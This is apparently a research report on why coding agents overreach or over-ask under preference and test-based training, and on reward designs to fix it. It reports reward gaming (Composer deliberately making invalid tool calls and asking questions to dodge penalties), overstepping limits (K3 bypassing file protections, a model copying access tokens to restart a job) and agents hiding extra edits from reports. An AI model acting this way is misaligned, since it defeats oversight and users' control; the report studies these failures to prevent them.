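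Extra work can look thorough, too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, as a common error in preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features. Neither point is specific to code, but a closing message that lists a fix, a merged function and three new tests probably impresses a hurried rater more than one that lists only the fix. A rater who reads the diff may well prefer the smaller change, so this step is less certain than the first two. Automatic measures of quality can also reward needless changes. Jackson and colleagues mention models learning to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score.

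By the time a reviewer or maintainer has to deal with the extra work, the training data already record a win.

Finally, the agent may apply the habit elsewhere, because the reward model learns to favor general features that raters tend to prefer, such as finished code or a long list of improvements. An agent could learn to act without asking and add unrequested changes while working on throwaway scripts, where this does little harm, and then do the same to a production database. Whether it does depends on how well the reward model distinguishes the two situations, which depends on whether raters treated them differently.

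### How 60:40 becomes 58 to 1

By the same calculation used earlier for the one-line fix, a modest preference for the broader fix can also become a near-universal habit. If 60% of raters choose the fix that refactors the date module, its reward is ln(1.5), or about 0.405, higher than the one-line fix's. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the broader fix over the one-line fix by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If the agent was equally likely to choose either fix before training, it would then refactor the date module about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the one-line fix.

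The next table varies the raters' split and the original model's habits.

| Raters who choose the broader fix | Reward gap | Broader fix after training, if 50% before | Broader fix after training, if 5% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.080 | 69% | 10% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 88% | 28% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 98% | 75% |
| 70% | 0.847 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

So a rare habit can become the usual one. With the same 60:40 split, an agent that originally refactored in one run out of 20 would end up refactoring in three out of four.

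This calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, that nothing else in the reward distinguishes the two fixes, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers may stop training well before then. The coefficient of 0.1 is only illustrative, and a larger one would weaken the effect. If developers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for refactoring, they would more than cancel the raters' preference, and the agent would refactor in only 28% of runs. The figures show how a small difference in reward can largely determine what an agent does, but they don't predict how often real agents refactor.

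### Do the raters agree mildly, or are they two opposed groups?

A 60:40 split in favour of the broader fix can arise in different ways. Every rater might lean slightly towards the broader fix and pick it 60% of the time, in which case an agent that nearly always makes it will mildly please almost everyone. Or 60 raters out of 100 might always want the broader fix and the other 40 never want it, in which case the same agent will repeatedly annoy those 40 people.

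If the pooled data contain only the two fixes and the winner of each comparison, both cases look identical and give the same reward gap of 0.405. Someone could distinguish them by showing the same raters the same pair twice and recording who chose what. Raters would repeat their choice only 52% of the time in the first case, if each choice were independent, and every time in the second.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criteria they applied. In their example of a college-admissions chatbot, most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Leaving this information out helps them a little but hurts the minority of users a lot.

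The same can happen with refactoring. If the clean-up saves 60 users one minute each and wastes ten minutes for each of the other 40, the average user loses 3.4 minutes, but the clean-up still wins 60% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

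With more than two options, the result can also differ from what the majority wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if raters see every pair equally often, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank the one-line fix first, the broader fix second and a clarifying question last. The other 49 rank the broader fix first, the question second and the one-line fix last. The one-line fix wins 51% of its comparisons, because a slim majority prefers it to either alternative. The broader fix wins only 49% of its comparisons with the one-line fix, but everyone prefers it to the question, which raises its average to 74.5% and gives it the highest reward.

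Raters who know this could exploit it. If the 51 falsely claimed to prefer the question to the broader fix, the broader fix would drop to 49% and the one-line fix would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, though an ordinary user clicking on a diff is unlikely to be that strategic.

They also tested the effect of pooling two kinds of judgement, using chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the unsafe response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets. The same problem would arise with code if some raters judged a diff on thoroughness and others on whether it stuck to the request.

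### How Composer learned to ask instead

A badly designed reward can also teach an agent to act too little. Jackson and colleagues describe how this happened when Cursor trained its Composer model on users' live reactions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid overeager editing, but under this reward the incentive to ask never reversed, and editing rates would have kept falling steeply without a change. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

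Cursor hasn't published the formula, but a simple example shows how a reward could keep favoring more questions. The agent described earlier edits code on all 100 of its requests, and 80 of those edits persist. Suppose it replaces its riskiest edits with questions, 20 at a time. The table compares two possible rewards. One is the share of edits that persist. The other adds a point for each edit that persists, subtracts one for each that doesn't, and gives nothing for a question.

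| Requests on which the agent edits | Edits that persist | Share that persist | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 80% | 60 |
| The 80 safest | 70 | 87.5% | 60 |
| The 60 safest | 55 | 92% | 50 |
| The 40 safest | 38 | 95% | 36 |
| The 20 safest | 20 | 100% | 20 |

If the agent is rewarded for the share, it can always increase its reward by dropping its riskiest remaining edits, until it edits only when success is certain. Under the points system, dropping the first 20 edits doesn't raise its reward, and dropping more lowers it.

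More generally, suppose an edit is right with probability $q$. It earns $g$ if it's right and loses $b$ if it's wrong, while a question earns $s$. The agent gets more reward on average from editing when

$$qg - (1-q)b > s$$

In the test-based training described earlier, a wrong guess and a question both earn zero, so $b$ and $s$ are zero and the agent should always guess. If wrong edits lose points but questions don't, the agent should ask whenever $q$ is below $b/(g+b)$. With equal gains and losses, it should ask whenever the edit is more likely to be wrong than right, even if the question is useless. Whether training produces too much action or too many questions therefore depends on how much the reward penalizes wrong edits and questions, and both penalties can differ from the actual harm or inconvenience to the user.

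Jackson and colleagues report a second exploit with the same structure. Cursor initially discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, so it never received a negative reward for them. The team fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures. An agent can evidently use a question in much the same way, to keep a likely failure out of the data.

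This account comes from Cursor itself, which gives no figures for the fall in editing. It is still fairly strong evidence, because Cursor changed the reward and the behaviour changed too. Jackson and colleagues argue that if a reward truly captures what users want, improving it must produce a better model. That is true almost by definition, but Composer's early reward apparently didn't capture what users want, since users who want fewer bad edits don't necessarily want fewer edits.

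### Does preference training reduce clarifying questions?

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied how chatbots establish that they have understood the other person. They took real conversations in teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had a model write each of the expert's messages instead. GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts to ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up or acknowledge what the other person had said. In the teaching conversations, 3.8% of the teachers' messages asked for clarification, compared with 0.6% of the model's.

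To find out why, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points during each. The first stage taught it to imitate example answers and had no clear effect. The second used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. As this stage went on, the model agreed less with the human experts about where to ask for clarification (the correlation between agreement and the number of training steps was −0.78).

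But preference training didn't detectably change how often the model asked for clarification. The rate was 0.47% before training and 0.93% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. If the experts wrote half of each conversation, these rates correspond to at most about five and ten messages, so the measure of agreement rests on very few cases. The preferences were also synthetic, so they can't show what human approval does.

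Shaikh and colleagues therefore also examined models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. With direct preference optimisation, clarifying questions, follow-ups and acknowledgements became 12.1% less frequent on average, and agreement with the human experts about where to use them fell by 42.5%. This is better evidence about human judgements, but the averages don't separate clarifying questions from the other two behaviours.

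The synthetic preferences suggest one way the decline could happen. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones. So when only one answer in a pair contained a question, it was preferred at most 43% of the time. If a reward model learned this as a simple penalty on questions, starting odds of 1 to 1 for asking would fall to about 1 to 18 under the assumptions used above. But the count includes every kind of question, and some of the rejected answers may have been rejected because their questions were pointless or because they were bad in other ways.

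A follow-up paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined logs of real chats with AI assistants. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. In an older dataset where people played the assistant, the rates were 2% and 5%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI assistants may differ from people more in how often they add unrequested material than in how rarely they ask.

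The same study tested seven models on requests from the logs. They asked a clarifying or follow-up question only 2.2% of the time when a request called for one, and correctly refrained from asking 96% of the time when none was needed. The models are now old, and none was working as a coding agent.

More recent work adds only indirect support. For each of 50 benchmark questions, *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) compared two correct answers, one that backtracked to correct itself and one that didn't. The language model rating them preferred the answers without backtracking. A rater could also mark down a question to the user, since it too is a useful step that makes a finished answer look less smooth. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still "scarce in practice", although researchers have since trained models to ask by scoring their questions on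 the final answers they lead to. That remark comes from a review of earlier work, not a new measurement.

### Moonshot's explanation for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's announcement of its Kimi K3 model lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation (Kimi, 2026). K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasises long, difficult tasks, and does not link it to user approval.

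The explanation makes sense. An agent that must work for hours without help will fail if it stops at every obstacle, so it will tend to succeed in runs where it makes its own decisions. Training can reinforce those decisions even if nobody liked them. Moonshot states the link as a fact ("As a result") but gives no experimental evidence for it. Lim and Neo describe it as speculation, which seems fairer.

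Their tests support the description of K3 more than the explanation. K3 edited files in response to questions about twice as often as the next model. All three models had the same system prompt and continued the same 100 sessions, so the prompt can't explain the difference. But K3 seems especially prone to only some kinds of overreach. Each of the three models did worst in a different scenario, and their average overeagerness scores across all scenarios were close (1.53 for K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, on a scale from 1 to 10).

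Moonshot advises developers to put explicit limits in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a project file with instructions for agents, but this may not be enough. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, K3 sometimes got around file protections even though the project's instructions forbade it, while the other two models stopped.

Other developers report overreach that fits the same explanation. Lim and Neo cite an example from OpenAI in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running. When it stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job. An agent trained to finish long tasks might well do this, though a rater who noticed the copied tokens probably wouldn't approve.

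### What else could explain it?

Test-based rewards explain guessing better than they explain scope creep. They give an agent no reason to ask questions when nobody is there to answer, but they give it no extra reward for an unrequested refactoring that works. They may still encourage broader changes indirectly, because an agent that doesn't know what the hidden tests check could improve its chances of passing by fixing the invoices along with the export.

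*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment on this. The researchers trained the same 36-billion-parameter model with different rewards, using vague requests and simulated users who could answer questions. On the coding task, the model had to list the functions that needed changing and was scored on how well its list matched the correct one. A second score measured whether the interaction took little effort from the user. A session failed if the agent asked a burdensome question or gave a wrong answer without asking. A third score measured whether the agent respected the user's preferences about interaction, such as wanting no questions.

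| Training reward | Task score | Low-effort interaction | Preferences respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task success and user preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task success, user preferences and effort | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on task success alone greatly improved the task score but left the effort score almost unchanged. The agent could have asked the simulated user for the missing details, and useful questions would have raised its reward, but its interaction still didn't improve. Adding rewards for effort and preferences improved interaction considerably and barely lowered the task score. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters when the model and the tasks stay the same.

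This result is weaker evidence that test-based rewards cause overreach. The effort score hardly moved, but it combines silent mistakes with bad questions, so changes in the two could have offset each other. The agents also only named functions in this task, so they had no opportunity to make unrequested edits.

The gap between Claude Code and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that the harness affects how often a given model overreaches. Training can't explain that gap, because only the harness changed, but it could still give the model a tendency that one harness restrains and another doesn't.

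System prompts also affect overreach, since stating the scope greatly reduced it in some tests. But they can't fully explain it, because K3 edited files in many of Lim and Neo's question-only sessions despite an instruction to keep changes minimal.

Some overreach is probably misunderstanding. In one of those sessions, the user asked whether there was a better way to handle some builds. K3 reasoned, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and edited a file. The doubt was reasonable, since people do phrase requests as questions. But training may still contribute, because a model that has earned more reward for acting may resolve such doubts by acting. If agents misread people at random, they should also often give an explanation when the user wanted an edit.

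This tendency may also start before any of this training. Shaikh and colleagues cite research in which models tended to follow instructions before anyone had trained them to, probably because their original training text contained so many examples. Preference training might then strengthen an existing habit. If it always did, more of this training should make overreach more common, but overreach's share of users' complaints has fallen. Developers may have offset the effect with other rewards, such as those for smaller patches.

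None of these studies isolates user approval as the cause of overreach. Sun and colleagues varied the reward, but they used simulated users and didn't reward approval of the finished work. The 2023 chatbot study included real human preferences, but didn't measure unrequested edits. Cursor's reward used real reactions to code, but the documented failure was that the agent asked too many questions.

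A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks in the same harness. The first copy would get a reward for passing tests, and the second would get the same reward plus one for users' immediate approval. If only the second made more unrequested edits after training, the approval reward would be the likely cause. If both did, the tests or the tasks would be more likely causes.

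## What changes to feedback and training could keep useful initiative without overreach?

Developers can already change what they reward, even without knowing what causes most overreach. As described earlier, raters judge a question before they see the work it leads to, and developers can start by fixing that.

### Judging a question by what it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the conversation continue before anything judges it. They worked with short factual questions that people had sometimes understood in different ways. Each distinct answer that annotators had given stood for a simulated user who wanted that answer. The procedure had five steps:

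1. A model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Every simulated user replies to each clarifying question.
3. A model uses each reply to write a final answer.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
5. The scores determine which candidate is the preferred one in each pair, and the pairs train the model through direct preference optimisation.

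Suppose ten users send "Fix the date bug in the export", and seven want the day first while three want the year first. Choosing day-first without asking satisfies seven of them, while asking satisfies all ten if they can answer the question. In the earlier example of ordinary ratings, an agent with the same 70% chance of guessing right won 69% of its comparisons against a question. The method also reduces the role of luck, because a guess that suits one user still loses points for users who wanted something else. Similarly, if 60 of 100 users want the date module refactored and 40 don't, asking first satisfies all 100, while refactoring without asking satisfies 60.

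Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted. The ordinary ratings came from an existing reward model trained on judgements of single replies.

| Base model | Answers directly | Always asks, ordinary ratings | Always asks, later outcomes | Chooses whether to ask |
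|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

The two middle columns are the cleanest comparison because those models learned from the same candidate questions and only the scoring differed. Scoring by later outcomes added 4.4 to 5.6 points.

The method taught the models what to ask much better than when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of question ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was somewhat better at recognising questions it could already answer correctly.

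Some of the improvement may also come from hints in the simulated users' replies. When Llama 2 always asked a clarifying question, its score on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, even though those questions had nothing to clarify. The simulated users knew the target answer. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed down the possibilities.

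For coding, the tie-break favors questions too much. If a question about the date format helps one user in 100, it beats the direct fix by 100 to 99. With the earlier figures, 100 people would spend two minutes each to save one person 20 minutes. A version for coding agents would need to subtract the time questions take.

Later methods do penalize interaction with the user. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) rewards a whole conversation for task performance and subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages the user sees. This should discourage unnecessary questions, but penalizing message length could also discourage the agent from listing its assumptions when it finishes.

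A single score for a long conversation doesn't show which question earned it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses final outcomes to train a model that scores each turn, and reports that this consistently beats a reward given only at the end. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) gives a question that makes progress the reward

$$R_{\text{turn}} = Q_{\text{la}} + \alpha \min(|\Delta|, \delta_{\max})$$

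Here $|\Delta|$ is the number of new pieces of information the answer supplies, $\alpha$ sets the value of each piece, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the number that count. The lookahead term $Q_{\text{la}}$ accounts for what happens later in the conversation. If, for illustration, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 3, a question whose answer supplies five new requirements gets 0.3 on top of its lookahead value. A question whose answer supplies nothing new gets the average lookahead value at that point, minus a penalty.

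This method is for open-domain conversation. A coding agent could collect many facts that don't affect the code, so the method would have to rely mostly on the lookahead term.

Waiting a few turns also doesn't reveal problems that only a later maintainer runs into.

### Rewarding questions that matter and that users can answer

Running a coding agent to the end for every candidate question takes a lot of computation. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoid this by scoring the questions directly. They reward a question if it asks for information that tends to affect success and that the user can probably supply.

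To find out what affects success, researchers sorted the gaps in poorly specified software issues into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 rewrite issues from SWE-bench Verified to remove some kinds of information. On 700 of these rewrites, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide credit for success among the six kinds of information. Each kind's Shapley value is the average change in predicted success from adding it, across every order in which the kinds could be added. Suppose an agent solves 20% of issues with neither an error message nor a version number, 35% with only the message, 25% with only the version and 50% with both. The message adds 15 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The version adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 10.

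The researchers turned the results into weights and trained CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before a separate coding agent starts work. The table shows the weights and how two models distributed their questions.

| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is going wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
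| Versions and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The weights are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. The confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as only indicative. The weights are also averages of absolute values, so they show how strongly a kind of information affects the prediction but not whether it helps or hurts.

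They argue that the information most often left out isn't the information that matters most, since 65% of poorly specified issues lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information. But their table reverses these percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most important kind and the most often missing.

The weights would also be a poor fit for the export bug. "Day first or month first?" is a question about what should happen instead, which has the second-lowest weight, while a request for an error message would get the highest. These weights are averages over bug reports for Python libraries, where an error message often points to the faulty code. An application that produces wrong output without crashing may need quite different weights.

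A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for concrete details a user could look up or copy, such as a stack trace or a Python version. The researchers acknowledge that a real user may know more or less than the issue contains. The person who reported the export bug may know exactly what the accounting software accepts without having written it down, and the reward would be computed as if a good question about it were unanswerable.

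CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores: how many questions avoid repeating what the issue already covers, how varied and specific the questions are, how many are answerable, and how important their subjects are. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward, so CLARITI can't score well by asking for facts it already has.

On 250 underspecified issues, with GPT-5 as the simulated user, the coding agent did about as well with CLARITI's questions as with GPT-5's:

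| Who asks | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Questions per extra issue solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 (22.4%) | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 89 (35.6%) | 5.1 | about 39 |
| CLARITI | 92 (36.8%) | 3.0 | about 21 |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the full issue | 104 (41.6%) | 0 | – |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that CLARITI reaches 88% of the performance achieved with full information. It recovered 36 of the 48 issues (75%) lost to missing information. Its three-issue lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much, but it asked 41% fewer questions, which spares the user real effort.

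Even so, a user could have answered only about 37% of CLARITI's questions in this test, hardly more than with GPT-5's. Rewarding answerability in training clearly mattered, though. Without that reward, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions at all. The researchers blame the clutter that unanswerable questions add to the agent's prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent still solved 29.6% of issues with GPT-5 Nano's questions, which were answerable just as rarely.

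All four scores are averages over the questions that CLARITI asked, so the reward has no direct penalty for leaving out an important question. One safe question can score as well as three that cover everything the agent needs to know. A developer who used this reward to train a complete coding agent would also have to penalize it for failing to ask about missing information, perhaps by including the final test result in the reward.

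### Training with simulated users who have preferences

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, the agent gets rewards for the task result, for asking low-effort questions, and for respecting how the user likes to interact. The size of these rewards helps explain what the agent learned. Full success on the task is worth 1. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer, loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and loses 0.5 for each one that would require the user to read code or documentation.

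Under this reward, a question that the user must check the codebase to answer is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.5. An easy question carries no penalty. After training on the task of finding which functions to change, the agent asked at least one question about every vague request, up from half, and still seldom asked about precise ones.

The habit carried over to fixing whole issues. Success on vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%, while success on precise requests fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

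Sun and colleagues then tested the agent with 33 programmers in 300 sessions. Its average overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. These results are encouraging, particularly because GPT-5 resolved more of the problems (85% against the agent's 71%). But the participants had the complete problem description and a correct fix, so they could answer questions that an ordinary user might not be able to.

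Some participants complained that the agent asked too many questions or overly generic ones, and that it kept asking when the details weren't available. One possible cause is that the training formula keeps each attempt's reward between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt scores zero whether the agent asked one burdensome question or five. The penalties therefore do little to discourage such questions on the tasks where the agent is most likely to get stuck.

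Participants also complained of over-engineering. None of the three rewards measured whether the agent changed more than the user wanted. An agent can ask a good question about the date format and still rewrite the date module when the user didn't want it to.

### A rating form with separate scores

Developers could measure scope directly by replacing the single verdict with a few separate ones. Cursor already evaluates ambiguous prompts and eager editing separately, and a rater could do something similar for each response with a short form:

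| Item | What the rater answers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the result do what the user wanted? | After someone has tried it |
| Scope | Which edits were neither requested nor necessary? Which necessary edits are missing? | With the request and the diff side by side |
| Questions | Could the agent have found the answer itself? Would a different answer have changed the work? Could the user answer? Should the agent have asked anything else? | Before seeing the outcome |
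| Report | Does the closing message describe every change and assumption accurately? | With the diff and the message side by side |

Suppose the user wants the day first, the codebase contains several date formats, and the agent's guess happens to be right. Its closing message after either fix is just "Fixed the date bug in the export." The four responses from the start of the report would then get these ratings:

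| Response | Correctness | Scope | Questions | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which format to use | Too early to judge | Fine | One, and it was needed | Nothing to report yet |
| Changes one line | Correct | Fine | One missing | Omits the chosen format |
| Changes the line and refactors the date module | Correct | One unnecessary change | One missing | Omits the format and the refactoring |
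| Explains the bug and waits | No fix | The requested edit is missing | One missing | Accurate |

A single verdict would probably rank one of the two fixes above the other without making the reason clear. The form shows that the one-line fix mainly needs another sentence in its closing message. The broader fix needs that sentence too, and it also includes an edit that belongs in a separate change. A developer could train on each of these faults individually.

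Before opening the finished spreadsheet, raters could judge whether the agent needed to ask a question, so that a lucky guess can't sway them. Different people could also rate different items, so that someone who is pleased with the result doesn't inflate the other scores.

Raters need an independent record of the changes to score the report item. If they learn about extra edits only from the closing message, an agent can improve its scope score by not mentioning them. Comparing the message with the diff removes that incentive.

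Reinforcement learning usually requires a single number, so even with separate scores, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary edits outweigh a correct fix. Separate scores at least make that decision explicit, and it can differ between a prototype and a payment system. The form also takes longer to fill in than a click, so a company might use it on a sample of sessions and train a model to imitate the ratings. It would have to check that model carefully, since both people and models disagree about which edits are necessary.

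### How a scope penalty can suppress necessary edits

The obvious way to use the scope score is to subtract something for each unrequested change. Suppose an edit adds $g$ to the rest of the agent's expected reward, the judge flags it as unrequested with probability $f$, and each flag costs $\mu$. The agent does better by making the edit only if

$$g > f\mu$$

The next table applies this to three edits, with invented values for $g$ and $f$.

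| Edit | Added reward $g$ | Chance of a flag $f$ | Penalty at which the agent stops making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two formatting functions, which some raters like | 0.05 | 0.8 | about 0.06 |
| Updating a nightly job that would crash on the new format, when tests sometimes run the job | 0.10 | 0.3 | about 0.33 |
| Updating the same job when no test runs it | 0 | 0.3 | Any penalty at all |

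A penalty of 0.2 would stop the agent from merging the functions but still leave it a reason to update the nightly job, provided the tests sometimes run that job. If they never do, the agent learns to skip the update, which keeps its diff small but lets the job crash.

A smaller penalty can't solve this last case, so the developer has to raise $g$ by testing the code that depends on the change, or lower $f$ by giving the judge enough context to recognise a necessary edit. The form's question about missing edits also helps, because it lets the reward penalise an agent that does too little. The disagreement between the two models that judged refactorings for Tian and colleagues shows that none of this is easy to get right.

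Penalising violations of limits the user stated is safer than penalising unrequested changes, because the judge can check the agent's changes against the user's words. It would also address a more common complaint.

An agent that loses points for edits may start asking questions to avoid making them, as Composer did before Cursor fixed its reward. Developers therefore need to pair the scope penalty with a penalty for unnecessary questions. They could also reward the agent for offering the clean-up as a separate patch, but they would have to limit these offers because the user has to read each one.

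### Instruction files, settings and memory

The judge's 80% chance of flagging the merged functions assumes that nobody asked for the merge. A team that wants duplicate code removed can say so in a project file, and both the agent and the judge can then treat the merge as wanted. The team can see the instruction, correct it and apply it to everyone on the project. Settings can do the same for one person, if they have separate controls for things that people often want separately. For example, someone may want few questions this afternoon, no permission prompts for tests and no clean-ups in the payments module.

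Agents don't always follow such instructions, and training on task success alone can make this worse. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, compliance with a user preference that required JSON, a structured text format, fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when training included no reward for respecting preferences. With that reward, the agent also got better at following eight kinds of preference that weren't in its training. So written preferences probably work best when training rewards the agent for following them as well as for finishing the task.

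Users can't write down every preference in advance, but an agent might learn them from earlier sessions. If a user has always meant one particular formula by "normalize", the agent shouldn't have to ask again. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* with simulated users who repeatedly left out the same kinds of information. They rewrote short programming exercises to make them ambiguous and gave 12 models five completed sessions from the same user before each new request.

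History mainly helped models solve requests sooner. On average, the share of requests solved within eight turns rose by 6.8 percentage points, while the share solved on the first reply rose by 15.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8's first-reply share rose from 24.3% to 60.3%.

Much of this improvement may have little to do with knowing the user. For three of the models, Xu and colleagues also supplied sessions from other users and tried several ways of managing the history. The table shows the share of requests solved with the first reply.

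| History supplied | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Other users' sessions | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| The same user's sessions | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| The same user's sessions, managed by mem0 | 11.7% | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| The same user's sessions, managed by A-mem | 29.3% | 11.7% | 22.7% |
| The same user's sessions, with a check for relevant evidence | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

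Other people's sessions account for 93% of GPT-5.5's improvement and 57% of GLM-5.2's. The examples may simply have shown the models how to handle this kind of exercise, or made them more willing to write code before asking. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained little from either kind of history.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two existing memory systems, Mem0 and A-mem, produced fewer first-reply successes than no history. Mem0 extracts facts from past sessions, and A-mem stores them as linked notes. A summary such as "the user works with dates" may preserve a fact but lose the more important information about what this user means by an incomplete request.

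The proposed method adds a model that first checks whether past sessions consistently resolve the current ambiguity. If they do, it points the agent to the most useful session. Otherwise, it lists what remains unclear so the agent can ask. This method gave the best first-reply results for all three models tested and changed the share of tasks eventually solved by at most one percentage point.

The benchmark leaves out two of the main dangers of memory. One is that preferences change, whereas the simulated users' habits stayed fixed. A developer commenting on *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* argues that "stale memory is worse than no memory" and wants a way for agents to forget. That is one person's opinion, but a rough calculation shows why a memory's age matters. Suppose a remembered date format has a 95% chance of being right today and a 2% chance of going out of date each week. If a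 mistake wastes 20 minutes and a question takes two, as in the earlier example, the agent should ask once its chance of error exceeds 11%, which happens in the fourth week. If a mistake would waste 300 minutes, the agent should ask today, because a 5% chance of error is already too high.

The other danger is that an agent applies a preference too widely. Someone who welcomed a clean-up in a throwaway script may not want one in the billing code. This benchmark could hardly detect such an error, because the right program is always the solution to the original exercise, whoever the user is. It also tests only whether an agent understands what users mean, not whether it knows how much initiative they want.

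An agent could reduce both risks by storing each preference with its date, the project it came from and the user's words. "Asked for duplicate date functions to be merged, reporting scripts, March" is much harder to misapply than "likes refactoring". The agent should also give little weight to silence and routine approvals. When it relies on a memory, it can say so in its closing message so the user can correct both the code and the memory.

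### What can written norms settle?

A new user has no history and may have no instruction file, so the agent needs a default. Several companies publish the norms they want their models to follow. These norms can also help in training if raters or a judge model compare each response with them and rely less on their own taste.

The 27 October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". To limit mistakes in carrying out a task, it recommends controlling side effects and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that in agentic settings the company expects the model to "fill in details autonomously" while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

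For the export bug, this norm seems to favour choosing a format when a mistake would be easy to fix and leaving the invoices alone. It doesn't specify how much doubt should lead the agent to ask a question. The norm narrows disagreement between raters, but two who both follow "as appropriate" conscientiously could still disagree about the one-line fix.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, most of which Amanda Askell wrote. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic mostly prefers principles with reasons to fixed rules because it wants models to use judgement in situations nobody foresaw. It also acknowledges that rules can be more predictable, transparent and testable, and Anthropic keeps firm ones for some especially high-stakes behaviours.

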